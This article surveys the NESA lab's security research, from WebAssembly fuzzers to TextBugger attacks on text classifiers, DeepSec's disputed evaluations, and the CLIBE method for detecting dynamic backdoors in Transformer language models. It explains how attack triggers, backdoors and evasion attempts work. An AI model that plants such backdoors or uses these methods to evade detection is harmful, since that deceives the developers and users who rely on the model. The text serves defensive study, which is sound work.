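
Zhang, Zhao and colleagues presented Waltzz, a recent example of a specialised fuzzer, at USENIX Security in August 2025. It tests the runtimes that execute WebAssembly, a compact code format that lets web pages run programs at close to full speed. A runtime must confine untrusted code, so a bug in the runtime can expose the whole system.

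WebAssembly instructions take their inputs from a stack of values and put their results back on it. A program might push 2, push 3 and then add them, which leaves 5. If a fuzzer deletes one of the pushes, the addition has only one value, and the runtime rejects the program before executing it. Waltzz changes code in ways that keep the stack valid. For example, it can replace "push 3" with "push 1, push 2, add", which leaves the same stack but gives the runtime different instructions to process. Waltzz also varies how instructions follow one another and pass data, and generates kinds of code that rarely appear in its starting files.

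Zhang and colleagues tested it on seven runtimes. It covered 12.4 per cent more code than the nearest competitor and found "1.38x more" unique bugs, which could mean either 38 or 138 per cent more. It found 20 new bugs in total, all confirmed, and 17 received CVE numbers.

Browsers run WebAssembly alongside JavaScript, and the two languages handle data types and memory differently. *Weaver* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) extended the work to the boundary between them. Earlier fuzzers had largely neglected this boundary because they tested each language separately. Ji is the paper's last author.

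## How did the group turn toward the security of AI models?

NESA was publishing on AI security before it announced its first fuzzing paper, MOpt, in May 2019. The earliest example on the NESA Research Lab's news page, from March 2017, is about multiparty deep learning, in which several parties train a model together while keeping their data private. In 2018, all three papers that the lab announced for the leading security conferences were on AI security. The first was about attacks through models that developers reuse from others, and the next two presented the DeepSec platform and the TextBugger attack on text classifiers.

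The table covers every paper the lab announced as accepted in 2017, 2020 and 2024, classified by topic based on their titles. A paper counts as AI security if it is about attacking or protecting machine learning models, or about the privacy of the data they handle. Papers that use AI for something else, such as finding bugs, do not count, and neither do prizes.

| Subject | 2017 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
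| AI security | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Flaws in software and devices | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Graph data | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Networks and web certificates | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Everything else | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 24 | 25 |

AI security grew from one in eleven of the lab's papers to almost half. Over the same years, the lab moved away from graph data and networks, the subjects Ji had brought from Atlanta, though it announced another graph privacy paper in March 2025. Its work on software also grew. Counting papers on deepfakes and AI-written code as AI security would raise the AI security figures to 8 for 2020 and 15 for 2024.

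The group took part in these papers, but outside partners led some of them. Ting Wang's group probably led the 2017 paper. The paper's junior author, Xinyang, also worked with Wang on "Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire". The lab credited two of the seven AI security papers from 2020 to Jinfeng Li and Tianyu Du, both at Zhejiang University. TextBugger was also the lab's own work. Its first three authors were at Zhejiang, Ji was the corresponding author, and Wang was the last author.

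### TextBugger: fooling text classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misjudges it but a person does not. Researchers had mostly studied such examples in images, where a change to every pixel can be too small to see. Text is harder to alter without people noticing, because readers can see every changed letter and a single changed word can reverse the meaning.

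*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) showed that small changes could fool text classifiers while leaving the text readable. The changes were misspellings, stray spaces, look-alike characters and near-synonyms. Many classifiers of the time looked words up in a fixed dictionary, so a misspelled "terrible" became an unknown word and lost its negative meaning, though a person would still understand it.

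Which words were changed mattered far more than how many. On long film reviews, changing 10 per cent of the words at random fooled the simplest of three test models 2.7 per cent of the time, while changing 4.9 per cent, chosen for their influence on the model, fooled it 95.2 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues also tested ten sentiment classifiers, most of them commercial online services, without access to their inner workings. The results for five well-known companies' products, again on long film reviews, compare TextBugger with an earlier attack, DeepWordBug, which always changed 10 per cent of the words:

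| Classifier | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words TextBugger changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AWS | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Facebook fastText | 67.0% | 85.4% | 5.0% |
| Google Cloud NLP | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |

On the other five, TextBugger succeeded between 65.7 and 97.2 per cent of the time. The reviews averaged 216 words, so fooling Amazon's service meant changing fewer than three words in a typical review. Human readers still judged 94.9 per cent of the altered texts correctly. The researchers told the companies, which said they would fix the problem in their next versions, so the figures apply to the services as they were in 2018. Jinfeng Li also worked on a defence, TextShield, a more robust text classifier that the lab announced in February 2020.

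### Adversarial CAPTCHAs at Alibaba

Defenders can also use adversarial examples. Programs that solve CAPTCHAs often rely on machine learning to read the distorted letters or pictures. An adversarial CAPTCHA is altered so that such a program misreads the image but a person can still solve it.

In January 2019 the lab announced that the Chinese company Alibaba had deployed the lab's aCAPTCHA system on its e-commerce platform. Ji already had a connection to Alibaba, since TextBugger lists him as a member of a joint research institute of Alibaba and Zhejiang University. In May 2020 ACM CCS accepted a study of text CAPTCHAs in large-scale deployment, and a journal paper, "Adversarial CAPTCHAs", followed in March 2021.

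Such a CAPTCHA may stop working once attackers retrain their programs on it. The dispute over DeepSec was also mainly about how to account for attackers who adapt.

### DeepSec and Carlini's critique

DeepSec, the platform described in NESA Lab's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, resembles SecGraph, the group's earlier platform for graph data. The paper lists 16 attacks and 13 defences. Half of the attacks are meant to make a model give a particular wrong answer, and the rest to make it give any wrong answer. The paper also lists ten measures of how well attacks meet requirements beyond fooling the model, and five of how well a defended model still performs its original task.

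In *DEEPSEC*, presented at IEEE S&P in 2019, Ling, Ji and colleagues tested defences against adversarial examples using two standard collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR10. They trained ordinary models, generated adversarial examples against them, and then tested defended models on the same examples. They concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective.

Nicholas Carlini of Google Research disputed both the method and the conclusion. His main objection in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (2019) was that the attacks had never targeted the defended models. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), a complaint filed on DeepSec's code page, he gave the analogy of a processor that stored its bytes in an unusual order. It would defeat all existing malware, but only until someone rewrote the malware for it.

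Carlini also found that DeepSec's versions of the attacks were too weak. One simple attack succeeded 30.4 per cent of the time in DeepSec and 66 per cent in Carlini's version, against the same model. Another attack's success rate rose from 76 to 95 per cent with its official code. For two more, DeepSec reported success rates of 75.6 and 82.4 per cent, while earlier research had reached 100.

The comparisons had problems of their own:

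- DeepSec averaged each defence's results over many attacks, although a real attacker would use whichever worked best.
- It gave no measure of chance variation. When Carlini ran one attack 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, enough to make many of the reported differences meaningless.
- Some tests allowed changes large enough to turn any picture solid grey, which leaves no right answer to give.
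- It put a weak attack ahead of a stronger version of it, with success rates of 39 and 16.3 per cent. But the 39 per cent came from only 134 images and the 16.3 per cent from 1,000, so the weak attack had fooled about 52 images and the stronger one 163.

DeepSec's developers replied on the code page that their paper had assumed an attacker who knows the model but not the defence. They argued that attacks tailored to a defence depend too much on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best. Carlini answered that the abstract and conclusions should then have stated the same restriction. A speaker at NDSS had already cited DeepSec as evidence that defences withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model.

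The developers conceded one error in how DeepSec had implemented PGD adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on adversarial examples. Carlini's *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019) points out that DeepSec had mixed ordinary images into the training data, used too small a model and trained it for 20 rounds instead of 83. DeepSec then ranked the defence below a more basic form of the same idea. The developers promised to correct the mixing, though they doubted it had weakened the defence, and defended the other two choices as a way to treat all defences equally. Aleksander Madry, whose team had developed the defence, largely sided with Carlini and wrote that mixing in ordinary images does make models less robust.

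It is unclear whether the correction was made. The developers posted a notice saying they had rebuilt all the code for readability and adaptability, without mentioning the critique. The *DEEPSEC* entry on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows 15 open issues and a last change on 21 May 2019. The lab's page still offers "Version 0.0".

Carlini had checked four of the attacks and one of the defences, and found a significant flaw in each. At best, DeepSec's results show how well attacks built for one model work on another, and even that is uncertain because its versions of the attacks are weak. UNIFUZZ, the group's later platform for comparing fuzzers, did account for chance variation.

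### From text classifiers to language models

In April 2020 the lab announced an IEEE S&P paper on the privacy risks of general-purpose language models, which developers adapt to many tasks. Its next papers on these models dealt with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most developers start from one someone else has trained. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) studied backdoors that pass from such a model into the models built on it. Wang and Xuhong Zhang were among the nine authors.

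The group also worked on making language models harder to fool. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023), an NDSS 2024 paper, presents a defence for Transformers, the design behind most language models. In a Transformer, a mechanism called attention sets how much each word affects the processing of the others. The defence varies this mechanism to reduce the influence of adversarial words, and it does not require advance knowledge of the attack. The researchers tested it on three classification and two text-generation tasks. Combined with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model, it was up to 33 per cent more robust than dropout alone. They also tested it against attacks adapted to the defence, which Carlini had found missing from DeepSec.

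### CLIBE: finding a backdoor without its trigger

A simple backdoor has a fixed trigger, such as an unusual word. A detector can find it by searching for words that push many different texts towards the same answer. A dynamic backdoor responds to a more abstract feature, such as writing style or sentence structure. For example, a toxicity filter with a dynamic backdoor might pass any insult written in an old-fashioned literary style. The texts that trigger it need not share any particular word, so a search for trigger words is likely to fail.

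In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore searched the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They reasoned that a dynamic backdoor needs a sizeable set of neurons, absent from a clean model, that stay inactive on normal text. A small change to the weights can activate these neurons even without the trigger, and they then push the model towards the attacker's chosen answer on almost any text.

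CLIBE tests every pair of categories, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", in both directions:

1. It collects ordinary texts that the model confidently places in one category, the source.
2. It takes a few of them and looks for a small change to the weights that makes the model put them in the other category, the target.
3. It applies the changed model to the remaining texts and measures how consistently they move too.
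4. It repeats this for every pair and flags the model if the most suspicious result crosses a threshold.

In the second step, CLIBE changes three weight matrices in one attention layer. It multiplies each weight by 1 + δ and keeps the δ values within a set limit, because a large enough change would make any model give the same answer to everything. It also rewards changes that make the model represent the texts similarly, as a trigger tends to do. It lets the change affect only ten tokens (words or parts of words) in that layer and fills the other positions from another text, to stop the model from memorising the few examples.

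For the third step, CLIBE calculates a margin for each remaining text: the model's score for the target category minus its highest score for any other. It sorts the margins into equal intervals and computes their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of texts in interval i. With natural logarithms, H is about 0.33 if 90 per cent of the texts fall into one interval and 10 per cent into another, and about 2.30 if they are spread evenly over ten. Low entropy points to a backdoor, because the changed weights affect nearly every text in the same way. A high average margin would be a simpler sign, but an attacker could hide it by training the backdoor to produce 60 per cent confidence instead of 99.

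Zeng and colleagues also proved a version of their intuition for a two-layer network with artificial data. In their setup, −1 is the true category, +1 is the attacker's target, and η is the network's usual error. Under the theorem's conditions, no small change to a clean network's weights can raise its output above −1/2 + 3η/2 on most inputs. In a backdoored network, some change of the same relative size raises it to at least 1 − 1.01η. If η is 0.1, the clean network's output stays at or below −0.35, while the backdoored network's reaches at least about 0.90. Transformers are far more complicated, so the case for CLIBE depends mainly on its experiments.

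These covered three kinds of dynamic backdoor, two Transformer designs and four classification tasks. CLIBE's average F1 score, which combines the share of backdoored models it detected with the share of its alarms that were correct, was above 0.90. Its average AUC was above 0.95, meaning it rated a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one over 95 per cent of the time. Three attacks designed to evade CLIBE, one aimed at the entropy measure and two at the weight changes, were not effective.

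Zeng and colleagues then scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found one that probably contained a dynamic backdoor. Given the method's accuracy, this single alarm could have been false, so they also sent Hugging Face detailed evidence of how the model misbehaved. They also tested an extension of the method on text-generating models altered to produce toxic language.

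CLIBE needs access to a model's weights, so a site like Hugging Face can use it, but a customer who reaches a model only through an online service cannot. It also needs texts on the model's subject, which ChatGPT can write. All six authors were at Zhejiang University, and they presented it at NDSS in February 2025.

### Work in 2024 and 2025

CLIBE was the only one of the 12 AI security papers in 2024 to focus on language models. Four others dealt with federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data, and one dealt with attacks on groups of agents that learn by trial and error. The lab was also involved in AdversaFlow, a visual tool for red teaming language models (deliberately trying to make them misbehave). AdversaFlow received an honourable mention at the VIS 2024 conference.

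In January 2025 the lab announced three papers on image generators, including one on detecting when a generator has copied an artist's style. In March it announced a Chinese-language survey of the security and privacy risks of large language models.
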